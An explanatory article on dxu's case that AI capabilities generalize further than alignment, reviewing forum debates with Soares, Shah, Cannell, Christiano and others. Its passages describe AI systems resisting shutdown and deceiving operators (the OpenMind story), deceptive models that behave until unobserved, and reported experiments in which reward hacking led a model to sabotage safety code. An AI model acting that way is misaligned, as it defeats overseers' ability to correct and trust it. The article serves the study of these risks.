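# dxu's argument that AI capabilities generalize further than alignment

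## The claim and where dxu makes it

In AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, "capabilities generalize further than alignment" is the claim that an AI system's problem-solving ability will carry over to new situations better than the aims its makers tried to give it. If so, a system could behave well throughout training and then, in situations training didn't cover, use its full skill to pursue something its makers did not want. dxu, a commenter on the linked discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, has argued for this view over several years in replies across many threads.

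dxu has written no treatise on it. The comments often defend views best known from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit with a pessimistic outlook on advanced AI. It is not always obvious whose opinion a given comment expresses. In one thread dxu announced that the comment was "speaking from my Eliezer model", and so made claims "which I do not myself necessarily endorse", though dxu did not reject them either. Elsewhere a comment opens "From my (dxu's) perspective". Support has also run the other way: when dxu argued about whether an AI could be tricked into thinking it lived in a simulation, Soares replied, "I basically endorse @dxu here". Nor is dxu reliably gloomy. Of a proposal to detect hidden goal-seeking inside a model by watching how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs, dxu wrote that it looked "very promising", and asked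 readers for objections that might curb the optimism.

### A skilled system with the wrong aim

A navigation app illustrates the worry. Suppose engineers tune the app to find quick routes, and for years of ordinary traffic it does. Then a wildfire reaches the edge of town. The streets nearest the fire are empty because everyone has fled, so the app sends drivers down them. The app is as competent as before, and its map and time estimate are accurate, but it was tuned for the wrong goal. Speed was a stand-in for what drivers wanted, which was to arrive quickly and safely, and on ordinary days nobody had reason to notice the difference.

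Most of the debate's terms apply to this case. *Capabilities* are what a system can do, especially its general ability to model the world and solve problems. *Alignment* is the degree to which a system's aims and behaviour match what its makers want. To *generalize* is to keep working in situations unlike those met in training. The fire is *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the situations in the training data. Travel time is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a proxy to stop matching its target when something optimizes it hard. The app would be an extreme example of the law if it could also close roads to other traffic to save its user a minute.

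The claim is about systems that people might not be able to overrule. Their competence is much broader than that of a navigation app, which anyone can overrule by looking through the windscreen.

### Soares's statement of the claim

Soares gave the claim its best-known statement in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). The post elaborates on a point in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, from the same year, according to *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the dispute. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with broad abilities at or above the human level.)

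Soares predicts that a team will at some point build an AI that generalizes far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for its most impressive feats. At the same moment, Soares expects, the AI's good behaviour will turn out to have been shallow. Soares calls this moment the *sharp left turn*. It does not require an AI that rewrites its own code; Soares points out that humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their brains. The post relies heavily on this comparison with human evolution, which critics have since attacked at length.

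Soares illustrates what he expects with an imaginary company called OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games and simulated worlds. The systems pursue objectives that operators describe in English. They let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for being switched off. They refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft and answer moral dilemmas correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy after all. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. Its training against convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely still works, but its training to accept shutdown fails. It begins trying to stay on, deceiving its operators where that helps.

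The same company instilled both habits, so the story needs a reason why only one lasted. Soares compares good thinking to an "attractor well", a valley that many slopes lead down into. Very different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to reason accurately and usefully, because one simple logical structure underlies them all. Avoiding wishful thinking is one of those lessons, so further learning reinforces it. But a system that has learned to reason well could have almost any goal. Soares calls the goal a "free parameter", and no comparable valley draws it towards what the makers prefer.

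A habit of accepting shutdown is even harder to preserve, because a system that is switched off cannot pursue its goal, whatever that goal is. This is an instance of *instrumental convergence*, the claim that very different goals are served by the same means, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. As the system gets better at reasoning, it gets better at finding reasons to drop the habit its makers gave it.

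Soares says the slogan applies only "once capabilities start to generalize real well", so good behaviour before that point is little evidence against it. Soares says in advance that a language model's skill at answering moral questions would be weak evidence either way, and expects AI systems to improve on various measures of alignment before the sharp turn, which would create false confidence. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change Soares's mind, and perhaps so could seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp turn, but Soares does not specify the thresholds. Soares admits that this is an inconvenient property for a theory to have. I think most readers would agree that it is a real drawback for a forecast of disaster to be compatible with nearly all the reassuring evidence that might arrive beforehand, because the forecast then has to rely on argument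 where tests would normally help support it.

### What corrects a belief, and what corrects a goal

The valley metaphor rests on an asymmetry between beliefs and goals. dxu, an independent alignment researcher, explained it in the comments under *New roles on my team* (2023), a hiring post from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. dxu argued that the universe provides a "ground truth" for capabilities. A learner can pick up arithmetic from many kinds of data that aren't about arithmetic. Even inaccurate data carry information, because whatever produced the error obeyed the same physics as everything else. Human values, in dxu's view, are complex and arbitrary, the result of one evolved brain architecture, and nobody knows how to make a learner converge on them as its goal.

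The phrase "as its goal" matters because the claim is about what the system aims at. Human writing is full of evidence about what humans value, so a capable system trained on it will presumably learn a great deal about those values. But knowing what people want is a capability, and a system could have that knowledge and still pursue other goals, as a con artist does.

False beliefs tend to lead to failures, such as a collapsed bridge or a wrong prediction, which give the holder reason, by its own standards, to think again. A wrong goal doesn't give a system the same reason to change, because if it gets what it wants, it has succeeded by its own standards. Soares illustrates this with clever humans, who are eager for more accurate beliefs but not eager to give up enjoying good meals and eat purely to maximize their reproductive success.

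A model's makers can correct a wrong goal if they notice it and can still retrain the system. dxu's version of the argument focuses on the point where that supervision ends. In an exchange with the commenter Ebenezer Dukakis, dxu observed that once a model is in use and nobody is grading its answers, it no longer receives any training signal that would penalize it for going wrong. From then on, "we're essentially at the mercy of the model's generalization properties".

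One could object that nobody is grading the model's factual predictions either, so there is no reason to expect its skills to fare better than its values. The best answer available to dxu's side is that a system able to learn from new observations can keep checking its predictions against them, but it can't check a goal that way. This answer is weaker for a system that cannot learn after training, and it is not an argument against keeping humans in the loop, which Dukakis thought feasible.

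### Two readings of the slogan

A second commenter under the hiring post complained that the researcher's explanation had not established what the slogan appears to mean. The slogan could mean either of two things.

On the *range reading*, skills work in more environments than values do, so there are more situations in which a system reasons well than situations in which it stays honest and kind.

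On the *training reading*, the claim is that if you train an AI with human feedback on diverse tasks, hoping for general skill and dependable good values, by default you will get the skill without the values. The commenter's reason was that for any good value, many other dispositions, about equally simple, would have scored just as well in training. Skills generally have no such alternatives, at least when the training is varied and hard enough that memorized tricks stop working. The researcher accepted the training reading as an accurate summary.

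The two readings call for different evidence. Finding systems that stay honest where they are no longer competent would refute the range reading, and people can look for such systems today. Beren Millidge's *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024) argues for the opposite view. The training reading is compatible with values that hold everywhere, if someone discovers how to instil them. It is also compatible with a trained aim that operates reliably in every environment but is the wrong one.

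dxu's comments fit the training reading much better. When Dukakis remarked that the worry sounded like "it might fail to generalize", dxu half agreed but proposed the word "malgeneralization": the system is "just not generalizing the way you'd want it to". The navigation app is a case of this. Its rule about quick routes worked perfectly well during the fire. dxu framed the exchange as a worst case, though, about an AI whose concepts have almost nothing in common with human ones, and did not offer it as a forecast for every AI.

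### dxu's threads

That exchange is about as close as dxu comes to stating the whole claim. No known comment of dxu's uses the slogan, which comes from Soares and Yudkowsky. dxu argues for the claim's parts: that values learned through a proxy diverge from the intended values in new situations, that competent work on long tasks requires a goal-directed system, and that such systems tend to become more consistent and harder to switch off. Combining these parts into one argument is a reconstruction, and dxu might not accept every connection between them.

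dxu has offered an explanation of why people on this side of the debate seldom rest their case on one argument. Yudkowsky, dxu suggested, approaches AI alignment with roughly the expectations one brings to writing bug-free software at the first attempt. Someone who starts there sees several lines of reasoning converging on disaster and does not need any one of them to be especially firm. Others start from the view that catastrophe is unlikely and have to be argued out of it, and for them, dxu conceded, the reliability of each argument is critical. A hole in the argument sends them back to where they began.

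Three more terms come up repeatedly in the threads. *Consequentialist reasoning* here means choosing actions by their predicted outcomes, not the ethical theory of consequentialism. *Coherence* means having preferences consistent enough that no series of choices leaves the agent worse off by its own standards. Someone who would pay to swap tea for coffee, coffee for juice and juice for tea lacks coherence, because after all three swaps they would have the tea they started with and less money. *Imitation learning* means training a system to reproduce human behaviour or text, as developers do when they first train a language model on large amounts of writing. It is usually contrasted with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results.

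The table lists dxu's main threads, oldest first. Some dates are ranges inferred from the order of the comments.

| Date | Opponent | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| By late 2021 | Evan Hubinger | Whether an AI trained to imitate a process that would deceive people ends up deceptive itself |
| Late 2021 | Richard Ngo | How far to trust a deep theory of rational choice that has few successful predictions to its name |
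| Late 2021 to 2023 | Rohin Shah | How powerful a search for plans an AI needs to achieve very large effects; whether Goodhart's law makes disaster likely |
| 2023 | Sami Petersen and EJT | Whether an agent that leaves some options unranked can be both competent and willing to be shut down |
| 2023 | jacob_cannell | Whether human evolution counts as a failure or a success of alignment; whether language models think like people |
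| 24 November 2023 | ryan_greenblatt | Whether an AI that can carry out long tasks must in some sense want things |
| Late 2023 to 2024 | tailcalled | Whether an AI built by imitation could transform society without becoming dangerous |
| Late 2023 to 2024 | Ebenezer Dukakis | What becomes of a learned stand-in for human approval once no human is present |
| Late 2024 | Mark Xu and Bogdan Ionut Cirstea | Whether reinforcement learning undoes the safety that imitation was supposed to provide |
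| Late 2024 or after | keith_wynroe | Whether every physically possible AI would find the same goals simple to describe |

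## Why dxu expects trained values to fail in new situations

### The dispute over evolution

Natural selection favoured human brains that left many copies of their genes, but those brains came to want other things, such as sweet food, sex and the respect of their neighbours. Soares takes this as a warning about AI. The commenter jacob_cannell drew the opposite lesson in 2023. Cannell estimated that humans have made more than ten thousand times as many copies of their genes as a typical great ape species, and argued that this makes the human brain a spectacular success for alignment. Cannell also argued that if high intelligence tended to ruin the fitness of the species that evolved it, there should be traces of intelligent species that died out. Humans couldn't observe their own extinction, but they could have found the remains of another species' cities, and they haven't found any.

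Cannell pictured misalignment as the angle between two arrows, one pointing towards the future that an AI's makers want and the other towards where the AI takes the world. The makers' gain is the *dot product* of the arrows (their lengths multiplied together, times the cosine of the angle between them). A more powerful AI has a longer arrow, so the same angle does more damage in absolute terms, but the gain grows too. On this view, no AI will be perfectly aligned, but perfect alignment isn't necessary.

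Some invented numbers show why this is reassuring. An angle of 10 degrees has a cosine of about 0.98, so an AI that moves the world 100 units moves it about 98 units in the direction its makers wanted and 17 units sideways. An AI a hundred times as powerful moves it about 9,800 units in the wanted direction and 1,700 sideways. Both results look good if the sideways movement is harmless. The dot product leaves that movement out, though, and it matters a great deal if it changes, for example, the amount of oxygen in the air.

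dxu objected to the fixed angle. A strong optimizer working on a slightly wrong proxy doesn't just go further along the same line, dxu argued. It reaches "an entirely different policy regime", a new space of options in which the proxy and the true target are about as related as two vectors picked at random. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular. With 10,000 dimensions the cosine between them is typically about 0.01 in size (one divided by the square root of 10,000), and it is as likely to be negative as positive. The AI that moves the world 10,000 units would now deliver around 100 units of what its makers wanted, or take 100 away, and nearly all its effort would go elsewhere. dxu's comment describes the dot product in the new space as "much, much larger", which appears to be a slip, since the argument needs a larger angle and therefore a smaller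 dot product.

Cannell replied that the arrows were only a convenient example and that a better version would weight disagreements by how likely each situation was to arise. dxu answered that a more complicated measure of distance makes it harder to specify any goal that counts as "close" to the right one.

dxu's example of a new regime was mind uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind to a computer. Uploaded people could live and copy themselves without any DNA, and dxu expected this to "completely shatter" the link between human behaviour and genetic fitness. dxu had some sympathy for the view that humans haven't reached such a break yet. The reason, dxu suggested, is that technology has so far given people few options that they like and that are bad for their genes. If so, the link has survived because humans aren't capable enough to break it, which dxu called "somewhat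 the point".

Cannell thought this conceded the argument, because Soares had appealed to history and dxu was defending him with a prediction. Cannell compared it to seeing the numbers 0, 1, 3, 7, inferring the obvious rule, and being told the rule is wrong because someone predicts that the next number will be 31. Cannell added that it isn't even clear whether an uploaded person counts for or against genetic fitness.

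Cannell is right that the historical record contains no sharp left turn away from genetic fitness, and uploading, which is hypothetical, can't supply one. But the record covers only the options humans have had so far. dxu's example gives a reason to doubt that the pattern would hold with a much wider range of options. It doesn't show that an AI will reach the equivalent of uploading, or that its aims will fail if it does.

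The human case is less reassuring than Cannell's count suggests, for two further reasons. First, natural selection doesn't maximize the size of a species. Another commenter imagined a gene that slightly helps its carriers reproduce, while each copy slightly harms the whole species. That gene spreads even if the species dies out. A large population is therefore weak evidence that brains are aligned with what selection favours. Second, selection never stops. People who don't want children leave fewer descendants, so each generation brings some correction. An AI in use gets no similar correction unless people arrange it.

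### How badly a proxy fails

dxu's picture of a new regime is an extreme form of Goodhart's law, and milder forms are common. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, a review of the phenomenon across economics, biology and machine learning, argues that selecting on an imperfect proxy always creates some pressure for the proxy to get worse. It also notes that the failure is often only partial. dxu needs a reason to expect something close to a total one.

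The researcher Thomas Kwa shared a way to work out when that happens in the thread *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. He writes the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an option and X is the error in measuring it, and asks how much V someone gets by picking the option with the highest U.

Kwa and Drake Thomas studied this in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, and the answer depends on how rare extreme values are. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread. Extreme values then become rare very quickly: of the cases at least four standard deviations above average, fewer than 1% are also five above. A very high total is therefore much more likely to come from a fairly high V and a fairly high X than from an enormous amount of either. An option that scores 10 on the proxy will have, on average, a true value of 5, so harder selection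 keeps increasing true value, but on average only half as fast as the proxy score.

The result changes if enormous errors are more common than enormous values. Suppose exam marks reflect knowledge plus luck, but a few candidates have found a way to add a thousand marks to their own scores. The top scorers will be cheats who know about as much as the average candidate. As selection for high marks gets stricter, it eventually does no better than choosing candidates at random.

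dxu disliked the equation itself. Writing U = V + X suggests that the true value is still there inside the proxy everywhere, with some noise on top. dxu asked readers to take two arbitrary functions and define the "error" as the difference between them. One can always do that, but the error then depends on the value, and whatever maximizes the proxy will probably have a large error. dxu thought a badly specified goal was like this. The proxy and the target agree in training by something like coincidence, and elsewhere they are "basically unrelated".

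Kwa agreed that independence was probably the biggest weakness in the model, but didn't think two arbitrary functions were a good comparison, because developers train the proxy to match the target. If the two agree on the training data, they do so because the proxy has picked up real features of the data. The error also has a natural interpretation, as the things people value that never came up in training plus ways of fooling the grader. Kwa expected that one could still prove things under weaker assumptions. He accepted that the work so far covered only some of the ways a proxy can fail, and didn't cover an agent deliberately gaming the measure.

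I think Kwa has the stronger argument about the word "coincidence", because the navigation app's preference for fast routes had a real connection with what drivers wanted. But dxu's argument only requires that the features behind that agreement stop mattering in the new situation, as they did in the fire, so the original agreement need not have been an accident. How often this happens depends on the particular system and can't be determined from either function.

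### Whether penalties select for good motives

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a more practical case for optimism. He pointed out that penalizing a model whenever trainers catch it doing something bad selects against bad motives, even if the trainers never find out why it did it, because models with bad motives do more bad things. The result could be a model that behaves until it is sure nobody will catch it, or a model with good motives. Shah thought good motives were more likely the more reliably trainers spotted bad behaviour.

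dxu replied with a string of phrases that began "but, but, standard counterargument imperfect proxies Goodharting" and ended in three etceteras. dxu found it odd that so many discussions came back to such a basic disagreement. Shah found it odd that people treated Goodhart's law as nearly certain to kill everyone, when none of the usual examples of it had done so. Shah knew this didn't refute the more sophisticated arguments, but thought they drew a "wildly strong conclusion" from speculative premises.

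Shah proposed comparing the kinds of model that training might produce:

- a model that simply does what it thinks is best for people;
- a savvy model that wants to help, but flatters its trainers because flattery earns higher marks;
- a deceptive model that wants something else and behaves well until it can safely stop;
- a bag of heuristics, which has mixed motives, like a human, and mostly repeats what has worked before.

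Training probably won't select the simply helpful model, because it scores lower than one that caters to its trainers' biases. Shah thought the other three could all score about equally well. He expected something like the bag of heuristics until AI was well past human level, with some models closer to the savvy type and others closer to the deceptive one.

The list shows that several kinds of model could earn good marks. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation space* makes the same point about reinforcement learning. A model in training tries out reasons for acting as well as actions, and the reward constrains the reasons much less. It treats this as a danger but also as an opportunity, because trainers may be able to influence a model's motives without working against the reward. dxu's side can fairly say that good marks don't rule out the deceptive model, but good marks don't make it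 the most likely one either, and dxu's short reply to Shah gave no argument that they do.

### What people would accept when nobody is there

Ebenezer Dukakis and dxu argued over an instruction like "improve this company in ways that we would accept after a lot of thought". While people are around to accept or reject what the AI does, "what we would accept" has an answer they can check. dxu observed that once the AI acts where nobody is looking, their acceptance becomes "purely counterfactual". The AI then has to rely on its own stand-in for their judgement, which may never have had to work without their feedback.

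Dukakis doubted that a person's absence made much difference. The thread had imagined an AI that models the world as quantum fields, in terms no human would use. Dukakis said that even this AI would have learned by predicting text. To predict the next word of a philosopher's book, it would have to simulate the philosopher and read the words out of the simulation. It would practise this constantly, so it ought to be good at finding out what a philosopher would say about right and wrong.

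Dukakis also pointed out that engineers normally test a model on data held back from training. The author of a held-back document isn't present during the test either. If the model's understanding of people only worked on past documents, its predictions about new ones would get visibly worse, and its owner would lose money and want to fix it. dxu found constant supervision hard to imagine, and asked whether Dukakis really meant that a person would check everything ChatGPT wrote before users saw it.

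This is a good answer to the fear that an AI will misunderstand people, since that misunderstanding should also spoil its ordinary predictions. It is a much weaker answer to the con artist's case, in which the AI understands people but wants something else.

### Learning values from human writing

Beren Millidge holds the view most directly opposed to dxu's, that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities do. A model trained on human writing learns about human values with little extra training, and judging is usually easier than doing. Most people can tell a well-run hospital from a bad one, but very few could run one. If the same is true of AI, a model should understand what people want well before it can bring it about, and its values should still hold in situations where its skills fail.

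Cannell made a related argument to dxu that language models and human brains end up with similar internal workings because they learn from much the same data with similar objectives. dxu said that this "proves too much", because the same reasoning would apply to a Solomonoff inductor, an idealized predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. It could also learn from the same data as a human, with the same aim of predicting what comes next. dxu thought it obvious that its inner workings would still be nothing like a person's, so one has to look inside two systems to know whether they think alike.

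Cannell answered that a perfect predictor of that kind would contain simulations of human brains, and that real networks resemble brains partly because developers train them on the products of human thought. But Cannell didn't claim this was enough for alignment. Humans have similar brains and still fight each other, and two ideal agents could have the same model of the world while wanting opposite things. Cannell's more modest hope was that a model trained to continue human writing may pick up some of its values, since that writing contains plans and value judgements as well as facts, and developers can choose which writing to train the model on.

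dxu discussed the remaining issue, the difference between representing a value and having it, with another commenter, simon, who thought of a language model as wearing masks. In simon's view, a model asked to continue a kind person's letter puts on a kind mask, and any goals it has belong to the mask. dxu denied that the training task directly determines the goals of the machinery behind the mask. simon came to accept that some general machinery produces the masks, but saw no reason to think it had a goal of its own, because a hidden goal would be an extra part that didn't improve the model's predictions.

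*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* supports dxu's view. Training favours simple solutions, and the essay argues that this helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations much more than "acting aligned with human values". It says the main obstacle isn't that AI systems will be confused about what their supervisors want.

Karnofsky (2023), in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, imagines training an AI to imitate a researcher called Alice. The data would constantly show Alice solving problems, but would contain very little about what she'd do if she could take over the world. Even her ordinary decency is ambiguous. Alice doesn't murder strangers for their money, but neither would someone who secretly planned to conquer the planet, because that would be an ineffective way to do it. An AI could therefore predict Alice's behaviour well and be wrong about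 the reasons for it.

Karnofsky wasn't convinced, because refraining from anything egregiously awful is a much lower bar than sharing all of Alice's values, and a realistic amount of training might be enough to meet it. He also thought an AI might do useful research without the long self-examination that Soares expected to lead it into unfamiliar situations. In the comments, dxu extended the worry to real people, who might not keep decent values through enough reflection because they can reason their way from a muddled starting point to something crazy. One reply was that this is also true of future generations of humans, whose values will change too.

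Even if AI motives are nothing like ours, dxu's conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares AIs with such motives to image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make when someone tampers with a picture in certain ways. People still find classifiers reliable enough to use, including on images unlike those in training. Alien motives might likewise produce good enough behaviour. The comparison is most helpful where a mistake does little harm and somebody can correct it.

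### Experiments since 2025

Researchers have begun to test how far a trained disposition spreads. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without saying so. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including praise for AI ruling over humans, while the original model gave none. The purpose of the code seemed to matter, because the same training didn't have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

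This is an example of dxu's "malgeneralization". The wrong disposition carried over very well to new situations. But the result fits poorly with the idea that values are more fragile than skills. A narrow lesson changed the model's conduct broadly, so perhaps a good lesson could do the same.

A second experiment bears more directly on whether good behaviour lasts outside training. MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, describe it in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that had not been rewarded. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage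 the code 12% of the time.

The team then gave the model standard safety training, using ordinary chat conversations. It behaved well in tests that looked like chats but kept misbehaving in tasks where it acted as an agent. Its skills worked in both settings but its good behaviour did not carry over, which is almost exactly what dxu would predict. However, more varied safety training helped, and so did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, which cut the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90% even though the cheating continued. The researchers had also set out to produce the problem, by teaching the model how to cheat and choosing tasks that allowed it.

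Filtering the training data may not be enough to keep bad dispositions out of a model. Developers often train cheaper models on the output of larger ones, and Qureshi, introducing an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, warns that unwanted traits can survive in subtle patterns after developers remove the visibly bad examples. These traits may also stay hidden until something triggers them. More hopefully, Evans's work on "persona vectors" has found patterns inside models that go with traits such as flattery or malice. Researchers can monitor these patterns and strengthen or weaken them, which gives some control over behaviour without a full account of what the model means by "evil".

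Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret because a model that respects the limits people set would get the same score as one that behaves well only when it suspects a test. To tell them apart, researchers need situations that the model takes to be real, or a way to infer its motives from its internal workings.

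## Why dxu expects long tasks to require goal-directed systems

A system can only pursue the wrong goal if it pursues goals at all. The language models of 2023 could write code and pass exams without seeming to want anything, and some people concluded that the worry about goal-seeking AI was out of date. Soares replied in November 2023 that those models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that their lack of wants and their weakness at long tasks were "more-or-less the same fact". Soares defined wanting by behaviour, so that a system wants something if it keeps steering back towards it whatever obstacles it meets. dxu defended this view in the comments, and elsewhere gave reasons to expect long tasks to require goal-directed systems.

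### How a long task produces a goal

You can specify a job by describing the steps, or by describing the result and leaving the steps open. dxu says a system has a "goal representation" when the description of the result is shorter than the description of the steps.

A house renovation might have 20 stages, each of which can go to plan, run late or uncover a new problem. There are nine possible histories after two stages, 59,049 after ten and about 3.5 billion after 20. A manual with a separate instruction for every situation the builder might face would need about 1.7 billion entries, while the goal, "a dry house with working plumbing, for under $200,000", fits on one line however many stages there are.

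That line doesn't specify what the builder should do on a given day. Something has to turn it into a next action, given everything that has happened so far, and dxu calls this a reasoner. dxu expects training to produce reasoners when simple rules about the steps stop working.

dxu's example of a task that doesn't need one is tic-tac-toe. A player can be perfect at it by following a few fixed rules (win if you can, otherwise block, and so on) without searching through future moves. In more complex settings, dxu argues, a system that searches for ways to reach an outcome will generally beat one that follows rules.

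How well rules work depends on how much the possible paths have in common, not just on how many there are. Tic-tac-toe can be played in 255,168 different ways, but about eight rules cover all of them. The renovation manual would also be shorter than the number of histories suggests, because "if a pipe leaks, call a plumber" applies to millions of them. dxu accepted that the crossover point, where rules stop doing as well as search, is an open question, but thought there was already enough real-world evidence that the long-term projects AI developers have in mind lie beyond it.

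dxu made another concession. Search can cost too much computation, so a system with limited resources does best with a mixture: rules of thumb for judging intermediate positions, and some search for ways to reach the good ones. Chess programs work like this. dxu still calls the mixture goal-directed, which makes the claim easier to defend but also less alarming. Even Shah's "bag of heuristics", with its mixed motives, might well count as goal-directed by this standard.

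In an exchange with Shah, dxu made the stronger claim that if an AI could do alignment research better than any human, some part of it would have to be running a more powerful search than human deliberation. The two were using a scale of "trying" that runs from reflexes at level one to very powerful search at level four, with ordinary human deliberation at level two. Shah thought an AI might reach that ability while staying at level two. dxu replied that humans are already at level two and lack that ability. dxu also thought a system couldn't get there on reflexes, because reflexes that are scaled up far enough stop being reflexes.

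I think the argument from human limits is hasty, because a system could deliberate much as a person does but know more, work a hundred times faster and run in thousands of copies. Large organizations already do things that none of their members could do alone, without anyone in them having to think in a new way.

### Plans too large to write down

Choosing a plan is dangerous even if the AI that chooses it leaves people to carry it out. Writers on AI safety call such an AI an *oracle*, and perhaps people could use one to avoid building an agent. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, and most of those do so in ways that are bad for people, because human values are complicated and ranking plans only by effectiveness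 does not favor the ones that respect those values.

Soares replied, in a passage dxu later quoted at length, that for a hard enough task nobody could write the plan down. A complete plan for a biologist's series of experiments would have to say what to do after every possible result, and after every result of the experiments that followed. A surprising result often forces a scientist to rethink the subject, so the planner would also have to do that rethinking in advance for every surprise that might happen. Sending a biologist takes far less work, because the biologist only has to think about the results that actually come in. In Soares's phrase, "Reasoners are a way of compressing plans".

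Chess has the same problem on a smaller scale. A full set of instructions for White has to cover whatever Black does. If Black has about 30 legal moves each turn, there are roughly 590 trillion sequences of replies in the first ten moves.

Soares concludes that an oracle faced with a large, messy task can do one of four things. It can fail to find a plan or run out of time and memory, and either makes it useless. It can produce a plan that involves running a reasoner as events unfold, in which case people need to align that reasoner. Or it can request each new observation and return the next action, for reasons people can't follow. The oracle is then making the decisions, and calling it an oracle gives people a false sense of safety.

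Soares conceded that cancer might not be messy enough for this, since an enormous amount of fast trial and error might cure it. The third case also has a gap, because the reasoner in the plan could be a team of human scientists. An oracle could suggest a promising line of research and leave the scientists to rethink it as results came in. But this works only for tasks that people can manage with good advice, and Soares was mainly interested in harder ones.

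Commenters tested the chess example by asking whether a perfect chess book could help a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. One thought the book might teach a hundred new concepts, each summing up many positions. Another replied that the beginner would still have to apply them, and would blunder. If so, even the best advice leaves much of the reasoning to whoever uses it.

### Whether a system that finds the right action wants the outcome

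Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected that a system can be good at finding the action that would best achieve X without wanting X. His test was to ask the same system for the action that would best achieve Y, and see whether it still pursued X. If it didn't, it may just be good at predicting the consequences of actions.

This test can reveal an aim that a system acquired in training, even when the user sets its destination. If a user asks the navigation app for the airport and then for the hospital, it changes destination but still favours quick routes, which is why it sent drivers towards the fire.

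dxu answered Christiano by quoting Soares on compressed plans. That explains why a system doing a long task has to keep choosing actions by their results. It doesn't explain why the desired result would come from the system and not from the person using it.

Christiano also pointed out that AI systems were already getting better at long tasks, so it should count as evidence if they still didn't seem to want things, and he asked for an example of a task that AI couldn't do without wanting something. dxu offered a test proposed by Soares, which is to train a model only on text written before 1990 and ask it what superintelligent machines should do. The test is whether the model works out that human values are too hard to write down and that it would be better to specify them indirectly, for example as what people would want after more thought. dxu added that existing models fell short in much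 more ordinary ways, so their apparent lack of wants was only weak evidence.

I don't think this answers Christiano. He asked for a task that requires wanting, but the test is about original thinking. Without an example of such a task, it is hard to know what would count against the claim.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, asked why people couldn't repeat the question at every step. Suppose an AI is working on a six-month project, and a person rates how useful each hour of its work looks. Greenblatt thought this training would be more likely to make the AI want a good rating for the hour than to make it want the six-month result. An AI that cares only about the next hour has much less reason to plot over several months. He admitted that this might work less well than training on final results, but thought it was unclear how much less. Training on final results is also expensive.

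Greenblatt compared this to a company, which can complete projects that take years even if none of its parts is aiming at the long-term result. Someone replied that a company contains many wants, since its staff want to please their managers, who want to please their own managers. Greenblatt agreed, but said that how dangerous a want is depends a lot on how far in the future the wanted result is.

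The natural reply to Greenblatt is Soares's fourth case, in which repeatedly asking an oracle what to do next turns it into an agent. The person and the AI together can fairly be called an agent, but the person supplies the goal and can change it. A participant in the thread accused Soares's side of using "want" in two senses. In the first, any AI that completes a long task wanted the result by definition. In the second, an AI that wants something will undermine its makers' safety tests. A defender of Soares largely accepted the distinction and said that how well people can see and control an AI's wants is a separate question.

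dxu's argument gives good reason to expect capable systems to have goals, in the modest sense that they will choose actions for their results and adapt when something goes wrong. It doesn't show that these goals will differ from the user's. For that, dxu needs the separate argument that training on a proxy instils the wrong aims, and the strength of that argument depends on how developers train the system. A sceptic in the thread made the same point, saying that the language-model agents of 2023 seemed safe because people chose their goals by writing instructions, but that this reassurance would disappear if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning.

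### Imitation and the training that comes after it

dxu had a related argument with the commenter tailcalled. They were discussing a language model that developers train by imitation and then adjust using people's choices between pairs of answers (a method called direct preference optimization). dxu liked the principle "If it's smart enough to be transformative, it's smart enough to be dangerous". The reason was that no natural category of world-changing tasks contains only harmless ones. The knowledge that helps someone treat a virus, for instance, may also help someone make one worse.

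tailcalled said that this was an argument against improving any kind of intelligence. If an AI kills someone because its user told it to, the danger is much like that of a human accomplice, and society can deal with it through laws. People who work on alignment are worried about harm that nobody asked for. dxu replied that the principle was only about what a system is able to do, and conceded that a lot depended on how one defined "transformative".

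dxu then made a more specific claim. If imitating people does make an AI safe, it also stops the AI from developing powerful new abilities, unless developers add a training step that doesn't depend on imitation. Safety of this kind is "bought and paid for by a price in capabilities". tailcalled suggested a counterexample, in which AI systems hire huge numbers of people to keep learning new tasks and then copy what they do. That could change society as much as farming did. I think it shows that imitation could be transformative, but in tailcalled's story people still make all the discoveries, so dxu's point about new abilities survives.

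Developers might also hope to get new abilities by wrapping a model in *scaffolding*, software that makes it check its work and try again. In 2024 dxu argued that this has limited value because it is mostly a clever way of picking the best of many attempts. If the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve, the best of 10 attempts is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase in attempts yields a smaller improvement. An insight eight standard deviations above the mean would take more than a quadrillion attempts on average, and someone would still have to recognize it.

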